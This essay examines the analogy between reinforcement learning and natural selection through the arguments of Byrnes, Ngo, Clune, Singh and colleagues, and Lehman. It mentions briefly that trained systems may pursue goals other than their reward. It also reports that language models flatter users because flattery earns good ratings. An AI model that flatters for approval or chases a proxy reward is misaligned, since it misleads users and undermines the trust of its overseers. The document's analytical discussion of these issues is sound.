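# The analogy between reinforcement learning and evolution: its strongest statements, its critics and the evidence

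## What is being compared: evolution, brains, training and networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. Natural selection makes heritable traits more common over generations when they help organisms reproduce. Both processes can produce skilled behaviour that nobody planned in detail, and researchers have long compared them. The comparison matters especially in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the broad intellectual abilities of a human, because natural selection produced human intelligence.

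The debate centres on one version of the analogy, the structural analogy. This is the claim that reinforcement learning shapes the large-scale structure of a neural network roughly as evolution shaped that of the brain. "Large-scale structure" here means how the whole is divided into parts with different jobs and how those parts are connected.

### A program that learns to play Pac-Man

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man in his 2021 essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The program is the agent, and the maze, dots and ghosts are its environment. At each step the agent receives the pixels on the screen and picks a move according to a rule called its policy. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, a long calculation that turns the pixels into a probability for every possible move.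 The adjustable numbers in that calculation, called weights, start out random, so the agent plays its first games badly.

Suppose that at one junction the untrained network gives each of four directions a probability of 25%. In one game the agent turns left, eats a row of dots and gains points, which are its reward. A policy gradient method, one common kind of reinforcement learning, computes whether a slight increase in each weight would have made the left turn more or less likely, then changes every weight slightly to make that turn more likely. The probability of a left turn at that junction might then be 26%. In another game the agent turns right, meets a ghost and loses a life, and the update makes right turns there slightly less likely. Over many games these small changes add up to competent play. Gradient descent is the general name for this procedure of taking small steps along a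 calculated slope. Engineers usually describe it as moving downhill on a measure of error, and they reverse the sign when the goal is to increase reward.

Reinforcement learning is harder in some ways than supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Nobody tells the Pac-Man agent which move was correct, so it has to try moves that look poor to find out whether they are. Rewards also arrive late. The agent may lose a life ten seconds after a wrong turn, and the training method has to divide the blame among all the moves that led up to it. When training ends, engineers can freeze the weights, and the network keeps playing with no learning algorithm running.

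### One trait under natural selection

The standard ingredients of natural selection are variation, heredity and differential reproduction. Suppose half the foxes in a cold region have thick coats and half have thin ones, cubs inherit their parents' coat type, and thick-coated foxes leave 1.1 surviving offspring for every 1.0 that thin-coated foxes leave. If inheritance is perfect, thick-coated foxes make up 52% of the next generation, 72% after ten generations and 99% after fifty. The population changes without any individual fox changing its coat.

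Fitness is the expected contribution of a heritable type to later generations, so the thick-coated type here is 10% fitter. The ingredients do not always produce change. If thick-coated foxes tended to have cubs with somewhat thinner coats than their own, this could cancel the effect of their reproductive advantage.

Natural selection also shaped brains. Genes affect how a brain grows, which of its regions connect, and how experience changes the connections between neurons. Where genetic differences in these traits affected reproduction, selection acted on them as it does on differences in fur.

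In each of these cases, an outer algorithm searches for or edits an inner one. In the Pac-Man case, gradient descent is the outer algorithm and the game-playing policy is the inner one. In the biological case, natural selection is the outer algorithm, working through the genome, and the brain is the inner one. Once the inner algorithm exists, it can act without further input from the outer one. Byrnes points out that people can answer a hard question without first producing several generations of descendants.

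The brain complicates this picture because it learns. A person's innate capacity to learn constantly updates their knowledge and habits, and Byrnes points out that without these updates someone in the middle of a conversation would be like an amnesiac. Lifetime learning is therefore both a product of one outer algorithm, evolution, and an outer algorithm itself, and this dual role causes much of the confusion about the analogy.

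### Learning as a kind of selection

The idea that learning resembles selection predates the publication of Darwin's theory. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain wrote about learning by trial and error in the 1850s. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, recounts that a family friend recommended Bain's 1855 book to Darwin while he was working on *On the Origin of Species*, and that Darwin bought it but never read it.

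The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the idea experimental support in 1898. He shut hungry cats in boxes, with food in view outside, that opened when the cat pulled a string or pressed a platform. A cat would claw at everything until something worked. On later trials it escaped sooner, and in one typical case the time fell from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike's law of effect, as he stated it in 1911, holds that a response becomes more likely to recur in a situation if it brings satisfaction there, and less likely if it brings discomfort. The Pac-Man update is recognisably the same rule in numerical form. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that learned in a similar way. It would try random entries in its own instructions, keep them after a "pleasure" signal and cancel them after a "pain" signal.

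Thorndike's law of effect combines selection and association. An animal tries different actions and keeps some of them, and those it keeps become associated with particular situations. Natural selection, as biologists usually describe it, involves no such association, so even the oldest form of the comparison covers only part of what a reinforcement learner does.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner made the boldest claim for the selective part. His *Selection by Consequences* (1981) describes a single mode of causation at work in natural selection, in the behaviour of individuals and in the evolution of cultures. A rat presses a lever today because earlier presses brought food, much as foxes have thick coats because earlier foxes with thick coats left more cubs. Past consequences explain both, whereas classical mechanics explains motion by the forces acting at the time. Skinner also held that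 natural selection fits an organism only for a future that resembles its past, and that learning from consequences evolved as a partial remedy. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, a paper in the same tradition, argues that evolution explains why animals can learn from consequences at all, and that explanations of learned behaviour have the same historical form as explanations of evolved traits.

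In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell applied the idea to thinking itself. He proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, in which the mind produces "thought trials" and keeps those that succeed. By "blind" he meant that the thinker produces the trials without knowing beforehand which will work. He did not require them to be random. Simonton later defined the opposite quality, sightedness, as *s* = *puv*, where *p* is the initial probability of producing the idea, *u* its eventual usefulness and *v* the person's prior knowledge of that usefulness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A lucky guess, however useful, has zero sightedness because *v* is zero.

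Campbell also avoided basing his theory on Darwin, whom he did not cite. Simonton later called the theory Darwinian and treated "blind" as "random". He drew heavy criticism and now considers both moves unwarranted. He finds it more reasonable to treat creativity and biological evolution as two cases of a general theory of selection. This is a weaker and safer claim than saying that one works like the other in detail.

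### Four ways to line up the parts

In this older literature, reinforcement happens within an individual's lifetime. The structural analogy compares it to evolution instead, and newer machine learning methods have made further comparisons possible.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with a phase of reinforcement learning. In-context learning is improvement at a task during one run of a trained network, without any change to its weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described an early example in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Researchers gave a language model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data it had not seen before. Meta-learning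 uses one learning process to produce or improve another. A modest example is an automatic search for the best step size in the Pac-Man agent's training, and a far more ambitious one would be a search for the update rule itself.

With these pieces on the board, people line up biology and machine learning in at least four ways.

| Name of the mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of the brain a newborn starts with | Counterpart of lifetime learning |
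|---|---|---|---|
| Structural analogy | Reinforcement learning | The trained network | Whatever the network learns while it runs, such as in-context learning |
| Genome-as-code analogy | None; engineers do this work | The untrained network that the program sets up, with the program itself as the genome | Training |
| Search over learning rules | An automated search for a learning rule | A learner equipped with the rule that the search found | Reinforcement learning with that rule |
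| Pretraining as evolution | Pretraining | The pretrained network | Later training, including reinforcement learning |

Only the structural analogy matches reinforcement learning with evolution; the other mappings treat it as part of lifetime learning. The choice of mapping affects how we interpret the evidence. For example, language models learn from trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), far more than the number of words any child encounters. If training corresponds to childhood, that gap suggests that the learning algorithm lacks something important. The gap is much less surprising if training corresponds to evolution, because the fair comparison is then with the whole ancestry of the species.

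Amodei argues that the phases do not line up exactly. A human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, while a language model starts from random weights, so training has to supply some of what humans inherit as well as what they learn. He places pretraining and reinforcement learning together somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. His caution seems sensible for all four rows of the table, because an engineered system need not have stages that correspond one to one with biological ones.

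Researchers do use specific mappings, though. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), which concerns the network design behind current language models, compares the slow change of weights to evolution across generations, and in-context learning to plasticity, an organism's ability to adjust within its lifetime. Evolution also gave rise to plasticity, just as weight training gives rise to the ability to learn in context. This extends the structural analogy from reinforcement learning to weight training in general.

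*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment in which networks went through simulated evolution, treated as a form of pretraining, and were then trained by gradient descent. The networks' error stayed flat or rose during the evolutionary stage, but the later training went about ten times faster, and their internal representations developed along a different course. An outer algorithm can evidently prepare a network to learn a task without making it much better at that task. The experiment did not test whether pretraining on text has the same effect as this simulated evolution.

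### What people use the comparison for

Some people use the analogy to describe how training works. They ask whether reward builds a network's large-scale organisation, as natural selection built the brain's, or only adjusts an organisation that comes from elsewhere. Measurements on trained networks can provide direct evidence on this question.

Others use the analogy to forecast how engineers will build AGI. Evolution produced the human brain through a long search without anyone understanding the result, so perhaps developers will also use a search to produce a general intelligence whose workings they don't understand. This forecast could be wrong even if the analogy describes current training correctly, because developers might find a more efficient method.

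Some writers also use the analogy to predict what goals a trained system will have. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans care about many other things, so these writers infer that a system trained on a reward may end up pursuing something other than that reward.

An objection to one of these uses may not apply to the others. Byrnes's essay disputes the forecast about how AGI will be developed. He expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves, but he says that however AGI is developed, there will still be very difficult problems of inner alignment, which means making a trained system's goals match those its designers trained for.

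Natural selection works through the number of offspring that whole organisms leave, while many reinforcement learning methods assign credit to individual moves within a game. This difference in mechanism counts against describing training as closely resembling natural selection. It has little effect on the forecast about engineering, which requires only that some automated search do the design work. Its effect on the prediction about goals depends on whether the argument for that prediction relies on selection among whole organisms or only on the gap between what an outer algorithm rewards and what its product comes to pursue.

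## The strongest statements of the analogy

### Training as the builder of large-scale structure

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, stated the structural analogy most clearly in a 2021 comment on Byrnes's essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He suspected that Byrnes had tied the argument too closely to the neural networks of the day, whose weights stay fixed once training ends. Ngo saw no good reason why a trained network would not eventually change its own weights as it works, much as a brain changes the connections between neurons.

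Ngo raised an apparent problem with his own analogy. If the weights correspond to the genome, a network that rewrites its own weights is doing something no animal can do. He answered that the analogy depends on which process lays out the network, not on a strict separation between levels. In his example, reinforcement learning turns the first three layers of a network into vision layers and a big region elsewhere into a language module. He did not expect the trained network to be able to do that to itself.

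Suppose a robot sees through a camera and obeys typed instructions. Engineers decide how many layers its network has and how they connect, but the weights start out random, so at first no part of the network is better at handling images than words. If Ngo is right, parts of the network specialise during training because the weight changes that make them specialise also raise the reward. Ngo claims that training thus does for the network what evolution does for a newborn's brain, which is wired in advance for sight and hearing. Testing whether reinforcement learning does this in present systems would require measurements, and his comment offered none.

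Byrnes expected people to do the high-level design, and Ngo conceded that engineers might build in a few big modules, comparable to the division of the brain into the neocortex (its folded outer sheet) and the older structures beneath. But he thought the trend was away from this kind of design. Even with a few modules built in, he expected training to determine far more of the detail inside them, as evolution determined the hundreds of regions that appear in most human brains.

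Ngo also expected reinforcement learning to eventually shape how a network updates its own weights, which would be a form of meta-learning. Evolution similarly gave animals both the layout of their brains and a rule for changing the connections in them.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had suggested in the same discussion that an AI system might never need to edit its weights after training. It could learn linear algebra, for example, by writing to an external memory and reading from it later. Ngo found this odd. A system that learned English in training and French afterwards would store the two languages in completely different ways, and if it later read a correction to a fact it had learned in training, its weights would still contain the old version. So he conceded that AGI systems will need some way to edit their weights while in use.

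Ngo's main question was how continuous this editing would be with the rest of training. Developers might simply keep running gradient descent with a lower learning rate, so that each step is smaller, or the system might use a different update mechanism that training had produced. Ngo thought the learned mechanism more likely. If plain gradient descent turned out to be enough, he said, he would move a bit towards Byrnes's view, though he would probably still think evolution a good analogy for the earlier phases of training. The distinction matters because natural selection is a different process from the brain's learning rules, which it produced. If gradient descent both builds the network and keeps updating it afterwards, there is only one process, and it looks more like learning within a lifetime.

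He would concede more if developers never built an AGI that learns by reading books, and instead relied on many task-specific systems with a huge amount of built-in knowledge. Shah had described this as a plausible, though not the most likely, outcome and had compared such systems to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training them would resemble the way people learn skills during their lives, and Ngo thought this was the most likely way for Byrnes to turn out right. The test is hard to apply because GPT-3 had a great deal of built-in knowledge but could also learn in context, an ability Shah stressed elsewhere in the exchange. Most language models since then have had both.

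### Clune's algorithm that produces general AI

Ngo mentioned the trend away from human design in a single sentence, but the computer scientist Jeff Clune had already built a research programme on it in *AI-GAs* (2019). An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, itself learns how to produce general AI, starting from simple ingredients. Clune contrasts this approach with the "manual path", which he thinks most of the field follows without saying so. There, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and someone must eventually assemble them.

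Clune lists more than fifty candidate building blocks for general intelligence, including attention, external memory, planning and curiosity, and calls the list very partial. Each block comes in many variants, and a variant that works well with one component may fail with another. The most ambitious combinations he could cite had joined roughly six to thirteen blocks, but a general intelligence might need dozens or hundreds. Combining that many might require something like the Apollo programme, and he doubts that research institutions are suited to it because they reward small teams for a few papers a year.

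Clune's case for the alternative starts from the history of computer vision. Researchers at first tried to program vision by hand, which worked badly. They then designed visual features by hand, such as detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From around 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let networks learn the features too, and the fully learned systems performed better and adapted to a wider range of tasks. Clune sees the same sequence in speech, touch and translation, and he expects the design of machine learning systems themselves to follow it. When he wrote, automated searches had already produced the best-performing network designs on ImageNet and CIFAR, two image classification tests on which many researchers competed.

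The history makes the step from vision to learning algorithms look smaller than it is. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones, but people still wrote the learning procedure. The architecture searches are better evidence for Clune because they automated the design of the learner, though they chose among arrangements of components that people had already invented.

His other main argument is that evolution, a simple and unintelligent process, began with the first replicators and ended up producing the human mind, so we know that such a process can produce general intelligence. For this reason, Clune calls learning as much as possible automatically the only approach that we can be sure is capable of working. In a review of work on evolved neural networks, Stanley, Clune and colleagues (2019) also marvel that a brain with 100 trillion connections came from a process with no foresight.

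This is sound as an existence proof, but it shows only that such a process can produce intelligence. One success on one planet is little evidence of how often such processes succeed, especially since only a species whose own evolution produced intelligence could ask the question. Clune lists the likelihood of intelligence emerging among the things we might one day learn from AI-GAs. He acknowledges that natural evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation, but he bets that researchers can find the principles that made it productive and apply them with far less.

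Clune divides the work into three "pillars": learned architectures, learned learning algorithms, and automatically generated environments.

Clune's discussion of architectures comes closest to Ngo's claim. He writes that animal brains consist of many different modules wired together in a particular way, rather than being large, uniform, fully connected networks, and that evolution shaped the whole design. He thinks building anything so complex by hand would be daunting, so he proposes searching for it, favouring architectures that learn well from little data. Ngo expects ordinary training to create the regions inside an architecture that engineers have largely fixed, whereas Clune would have the search choose the architecture as well.

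Clune describes two methods for producing learning algorithms. One keeps gradient descent as the learner's rule and searches for initial weights from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to master any task of a given kind. The other trains a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, on many related tasks. Within any one task the network's weights stay fixed, and it learns through changes in its internal activity. On simple reinforcement learning problems, networks trained this way have learned when to explore and when to exploit what they already know. They can be trained with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning, so here reinforcement learning produces a learner, as Ngo's analogy requires.

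Clune's own group went a step closer to Ngo's forecast with a method called differentiable plasticity. Every connection in the network has two parts. The outer process sets one part, which stays fixed for the agent's lifetime. The other part changes as the network runs, following the principle from neuroscience that neurons that fire together wire together. These networks outperformed standard recurrent ones on some problems that required remembering a lot of information. They change their own weights during use without gradient descent, though people chose the principle they follow.

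Environments are the least studied pillar and, Clune thinks, probably the hardest. A learner can become only as capable as its environment requires. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, has produced superb Go players, but no amount of Go will teach an agent to drive or write poetry. Clune considers it unrealistic to solve this problem by defining intelligence, measuring it and rewarding whatever raises the score. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so the scores could not guide selection. A score can also mislead the search. Rewarding faster ways to heat food would not have led to the microwave oven, because the technology came out of radar.

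Clune proposes an open-ended process that keeps generating new challenges along with agents that can meet them. He takes the idea from ecology, where gazelles create an opening for cheetahs, and cheetahs create one for the microbes that live inside them. That process is not directed at intelligence. Clune admits he does not know how to decide which new environments are worth keeping, but he suggests two requirements. Agents from earlier environments should master the new one faster than agents that start from scratch, which would favour environments with some structure in common. They should also still have something to learn there, which would rule out environments that are too easy or impossibly hard. He and his colleagues had already taken a first step with POET, a program that generates obstacle courses for simulated robots.

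Clune thinks an AI-GA is more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but he is highly uncertain. He expects the manual path to deliver the more useful systems in the near to middle term. It also makes better use of limited computing power, and he concedes that AI-GAs need more computation than is yet available, possibly by orders of magnitude. He would be much more confident if vastly more computing power appeared tomorrow. People would still choose some ingredients of an AI-GA, such as the kinds of artificial neuron and the use of populations of agents, but he hypothesises that there would be fewer to find than on the manual path.

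One of Clune's replies weakens the argument. He says that if researchers on the manual path discover that a few simple principles are enough, this would vindicate his approach, since a system that learns everything from a few basic principles is more like an AI-GA than a hand-assembled machine. But Byrnes also expects a fairly simple algorithm that learns nearly everything else from data, and he expects people to write it. If that outcome counts as a success for AI-GAs, the two men disagree about much less than you would expect from their labels.

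The outer process in Clune's AI-GAs can be an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates candidates and keeps the best, but it can also use policy gradients or other gradient methods. Clune therefore insists that AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach". He adds that many machine learning researchers have written off evolutionary methods, and he does not want them to dismiss his idea by association. He uses evolution to show that a simple outer process can produce an intelligent learner, so the objection that gradient descent doesn't work like natural selection does little to weaken his argument.

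Clune also answers the complaint that machine learning needs too much data. Evolution was slow and wasteful, but it produced people who can learn a new task from a few examples. He expects the same of an AI-GA. The outer process may use enormous amounts of experience, as long as the system it produces needs little to handle a new problem, such as recognising a disease that appeared last month.

### Evolution as the designer of rewards and learning rules

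In reinforcement learning, reward is usually described as coming from outside the agent. A Pac-Man program gets its points from the game, and a programmer decided what earns them. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that an animal's reward signals always arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system. Food is rewarding because the animal's nervous system evolved to make it so. In this version of the analogy, an animal does reinforcement learning during its life, and evolution determines what it finds rewarding.

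Singh and colleagues turn this into a definition. Take an agent *A* with a fixed way of learning, a set of possible reward functions, and a range of environments that the agent might be born into. A reward function assigns a number to each state the agent can be in. Put the agent in one environment *E* with one reward function *r*, and let it live and learn. This produces a life history, *h*. A separate fitness function *F* then gives the whole history a score. The optimal reward function *r*\* is the one with the highest expected fitness:

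*r*\* = argmax over *r* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], where *h* is the history of *A* learning in *E* with reward *r*, and the average is over the environments *E*.

The agent has no access to *F* and tries only to collect reward, while *F* determines which rewards are good to be born with. The definition doesn't require *r*\* to resemble *F*, and in their experiments the two differed.

The first experiment used a six-by-six grid, divided by barriers into four rooms. Each simulated animal found food in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from one animal to the next. Eating relieved an animal's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. The animals learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much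 future reward each action will bring, and each lived for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

| State of the animal | Reward under the best function found |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

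Fitness measured only the absence of hunger, but animals rewarded for that alone did very poorly. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to the learning method, which explores more when some rewards are negative. A fairer comparison is with the best function that could give any two values, one for being fed and one for everything else. Many functions beat that one too, and all of them gave a hungry animal less reward when it was also thirsty. This penalty had to be about the right size, and it worked best at 0.04, the gap between the first two rows of the table. Some functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the animals drank plenty but ate too little.

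The second experiment, in which the animal had two boxes, produced something like curiosity. A closed box normally contained food, but the food escaped unless the animal opened the box and ate on the next step. In one version, food appeared only after the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the animal did during those steps could affect its fitness at the time. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry animal slightly more reward when a box was half open, so the animal learned to open boxes long before they contained food, which an observer would probably have called play. When food arrived, it immediately began eating at nearly its full rate, while animals with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

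In both experiments, the inherited reward can include water because water helps in every environment, but the animal has to learn where the water is because its location differs from one life to the next. This is a more specific account of what evolution contributes than the remark that evolution made brains.

The experiments searched for good reward functions without simulating evolution. The computer tested every function on a list and picked the best, with no parents, offspring or mutations, and Singh and colleagues say their framework does not require any particular search process. Their results show which rewards would be worth inheriting in these small worlds, but not whether natural selection would find them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) is closer to biology. Its agents search for food in a simulated physical world, and each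 inherits a reward function from a parent and uses reinforcement learning to get more reward. No central procedure ranks the agents. Each agent's chances of reproducing and dying depend on its own age and energy, so the population can grow or shrink, and the reward functions that spread should be those that help the population grow.

Animals inherit a starting point for learning as well as rewards. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* describes evolution and learning as two optimisation loops that affect each other. Evolution adjusts the network's starting state so that it can learn well, and what the animal learns affects its fitness, which influences further evolution. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

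Evolution also shaped the rule by which animals learn. In 2025 Joel Lehman, a machine learning researcher who had worked with Stanley and Clune, saw a close parallel to human evolution in a new system built by a team led by Junhyuk Oh. In that system, one neural network, the meta-network, served as the reinforcement learning algorithm for a population of agents playing Atari video games, and the agents' results were used to improve the meta-network. Lehman saw the parallel because a slow process was designing a fast one, just as evolution took billions of years to shape how people learn within a single lifetime.

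Lehman was careful not to take the parallel too far. The team's new way of describing possible learning algorithms was broad enough to include novel ones and smooth enough to search, but he noted that it excluded truly different conceptions of reinforcement learning, and that including them would take new human insight. The system also improved through a long series of small steps, each based on an estimate of what would help, and he doubted that this method would lead to boundless innovation. He mentioned two alternatives, evolutionary algorithms and language models that write new learning algorithms as code, and thought most researchers favoured the second.

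Lehman also observed that methods like this don't address the problem of choosing the reward. People find it very hard to write a reward that captures what they want in complicated real situations, and he gave the example of language models that flatter users because flattery gets good ratings. Oh's team took the rewards as given and searched for a learning rule, whereas Singh and colleagues had earlier fixed the learning rule and searched for a reward. Animals got both from evolution, so each experiment automates only part of what evolution did according to the nested version of the analogy.

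### Where the three versions part ways

The statements disagree most sharply about the role of reinforcement learning. Ngo gives it evolution's role of building the learner, whereas Singh and colleagues treat it as what the finished learner does, using a reward that evolution selected. Clune's version allows either view, because it gives evolution's role to whatever outer process designs the learner. Reinforcement learning has both roles in the recurrent networks he describes. A policy gradient method trains the network over many tasks, and the trained network then does its own reinforcement learning within each new task.

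The versions also lead to different predictions. If Ngo is right, researchers who look inside networks trained by reinforcement learning should find specialised regions that the training created, and future systems should keep learning while in use by a mechanism other than ordinary gradient descent. Researchers can already check the first prediction. Clune's main prediction is that learned architectures, learning algorithms and environments will overtake hand-designed ones as computing power grows. He sets no date and expects hand-designed systems to stay ahead for a long time, so a long lead for them would be only weak evidence against him.

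The nested version makes the most definite prediction about behaviour. An agent with a well-chosen reward should care about things that are not part of fitness, such as water or opening boxes, and should pursue them even when they bring no benefit. What it cares about should depend on the world its kind has lived in. If thirst did not interfere with eating, a penalty for thirst would only distract the animal from food, and a search for the best reward should drop it. The best reward should also depend on the agent's limitations, because *r*\* is optimal for one particular learner. An animal that could work out from the start that water makes eating possible would have much less need for a built-in dislike of thirst.

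## Byrnes's objection: engineers, not a search, do evolution's work

In all of these versions, an automated process does some of the work of designing an intelligent system. In March 2021 Steven Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that AGI is unlikely to be developed that way. He thinks that searching automatically for a learning algorithm would take far more computing power than having engineers design one, and would produce an algorithm that runs more slowly.

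### The three ingredients

Byrnes splits the forecast he rejects into three ingredients. "Outer + Inner" means that people write and run an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. "Outer As Lead Designer" means that the search does most of the design work, so the engineers cannot explain how the inner algorithm works. Byrnes imagines a trained network that contains its own reinforcement learner and its own tree search (a method of looking ahead through possible sequences of moves), without the people who trained it knowing that either is there. "Inner As AGI" means that the inner algorithm is the AGI, and can answer a hard question with the outer algorithm switched off.

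Any automated optimiser counts as an outer algorithm here, so the objection doesn't depend on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection.

Byrnes doubts only that all three ingredients will occur together, and he is willing to predict an AGI with two of them. Without "Outer As Lead Designer", an automated search merely adjusts a handful of settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, in an algorithm that people wrote. Byrnes finds it entirely plausible that developers will use such searches, because every learning algorithm has settings that involve trade-offs, and trying many values is often the best way to choose them. Without "Inner As AGI", the outer algorithm has to keep running while the system thinks. Byrnes considers this likely, and it is also how he understands human learning.

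### The genome as source code

Byrnes prefers the genome-as-code analogy. In his version, the genome corresponds to the code repository for training and running a Pac-Man agent, and an adult's way of thinking and acting corresponds to the trained agent. Engineers take the place of evolution, which Byrnes jokingly calls intelligent design.

One commenter proposed restoring evolution to the analogy by adding a row at the top of the table. The row matches genomes, which evolve over millions of generations as organisms with better genes outcompete others, with code libraries, which evolve over thousands of days as software with better code wins out in the economy, in the contest for academic prestige and in the minds of individual researchers. This describes the industry fairly and gives evolution a counterpart, but it does little to support the forecast, because programmers write the new variants,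 usually with a reason for each change and an understanding of what they wrote.

Another commenter identified three levels in both columns: evolution working on the genome, long-term learning, and the brain solving a particular task. The commenter argued that evolution works on far fewer parameters than learning does, and ones that are easier to interpret, so using a genetic algorithm to tune an AGI's settings would produce a very similar set of levels. Byrnes agreed that this kind of tuning is the counterpart of evolution in his own analogy, and that developers will probably do it. But he would not call it the evolution analogy, because a person would have done most of the design.

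Byrnes thinks the neocortex runs a learning algorithm that builds a predictive model of the world and chooses actions that tend to bring reward, while a separate system calculates the reward. He thinks a search is unlikely to discover both, tangled together in one black box. He expects engineers to write something like the neocortex's algorithm, largely ignore the rest of the brain, and add their own reward function, starting with whatever is easy and improving it by trial and error.

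### What the history of engineering suggests

Byrnes first argues from engineering's track record. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied flying animals and aerodynamics, used whatever tools were available, and built and tested prototypes, rather than evolving a design by testing generations of body plans in a simulator. The Wright brothers likewise borrowed from soaring birds. As far as Byrnes knows, researchers working on artificial photosynthesis, which turns sunlight directly into fuel, use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in a particular spot.

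A commenter replied that machine learning differs from these fields because it already relies on massive automated search. The commenter argued that its inner algorithms had improved enormously while the outer ones had changed very little, and that if its early successes came from search, it would not be very surprising if later ones did too.

Byrnes largely agreed, saying that outside views go only so far. He conceded that roboticists would probably overlook an evolutionary method even if it were the best way to build a flapping robot, whereas machine learning researchers would probably think of it. But he said the changes in outer algorithms should not be forgotten. The previous decade had brought the Transformer and other inventions that made networks easier to train, and he expected more. The reply seems to me to rule out flight as evidence, but it doesn't settle who will invent the next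 learning algorithm.

Byrnes cites a more relevant track record on that question. He says people invented, understood and programmed all the well-known learning algorithms, and no automated search discovered any of them. Critics disputed this, citing automated searches for learning rules and GPT-3's ability to learn from examples. Byrnes later added a note accepting that GPT-3 is a learning algorithm in a sense, but saying he doesn't think that kind is enough for AGI.

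People once wrote every image classifier by hand too, so this track record needs an explanation. Byrnes asks why, if a learning algorithm is a good way to produce an image classifier, we shouldn't use one to produce a learning algorithm. He answers that automated design works best for algorithms that need little compute to run and are extremely complicated. A trained classifier can run thousands of times a second, so a search can test it repeatedly, and it has to capture messy facts about the world, such as the shapes and colours of trucks, that nobody could write down in full. By contrast, a learning algorithm may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and it works by a few general principles, for example that things seen once will probably turn up again.

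Both halves of this rule can be disputed. A search could avoid much of the computation by testing candidate learning rules on small, quick problems, provided that the winners also did well on large ones. And Clune, who lists more than fifty possible building blocks, would dispute that the algorithm for a general intelligence is simple. Byrnes's best evidence here is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its learning algorithm was rather complicated and combined many techniques, but people wrote every part of it except perhaps the values of some settings.

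Byrnes argues that people haven't already written an AGI's learning algorithm because some learning algorithms are better than others and the right one didn't exist yet, just as nobody could have built GPT-3 in 2015, before the Transformer. He gives a different reason for evolution's slowness. A capable learning algorithm also needs a suitable reward, enough brain tissue and the right surroundings, which for people include a culture full of ideas. Programmers can supply that culture from the start, but early humans had no incentive to share ideas if nobody was listening, or to listen if nobody was sharing any.

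He also argues that the capacity to reason doesn't require a separate search, because reinforcement learning can teach a system a chain of reasoning just as it teaches a sequence of actions. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve step-by-step reasoning in language models, which supports his claim.

A critic also accused Byrnes of ignoring the "Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods which exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Byrnes thought the thesis supported his view. He read it as a warning against writing facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, into a program, and pointed out that every success Sutton cites is a learning algorithm that a person wrote.

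### Five ways to acquire an understanding of the world

Byrnes expects an AGI to be able to study a subject that is new to it, work out which considerations are relevant and form new concepts that build on one another. He asks which part of the system would do this, and where its starting knowledge would come from.

| Case | Can the inner algorithm build up knowledge by itself after training? | Where does its starting knowledge come from? |
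|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, the outer algorithm has to keep running | The same continuous learning process |
| 2 | Yes | Nowhere; it starts from scratch on every run |
| 3 | Yes | Earlier versions of the algorithm |
| 4 | Yes | People build it in |
| 5 | Yes | The outer algorithm builds it in |

Byrnes thinks Case 1, human learning, is a very plausible model for AGI. If a system has learned that demand curves usually slope down, and then reads that many studies find no loss of jobs from a minimum wage, it has to form a subtler view that reconciles the two and then build on it. In Case 1, it does this the same way whether it meets the conflict during training or while answering a user's question. It can use what it learns in the first five minutes of work on a problem during the next five. Case 1 fails as an evolution analogy because people don't wait for natural selection to update their beliefs.

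**Restarting from scratch.** Case 2 is how the brain evolved. Byrnes argues that people learn almost everything they know during their own lives, because the whole genome takes up less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons). After a reader objected, he added that the number of synapses doesn't measure stored information, but he thought his conclusion held even under very conservative assumptions.

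In the simplest version of this case, every run has to last long enough for the system to learn about the world from nothing, which takes a child years. Byrnes admits that no law of physics prevents a machine from doing it in a millisecond. But early versions of an AGI would presumably barely work, so he thinks it fairly safe to assume that each run would take weeks or months, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took more than a year.

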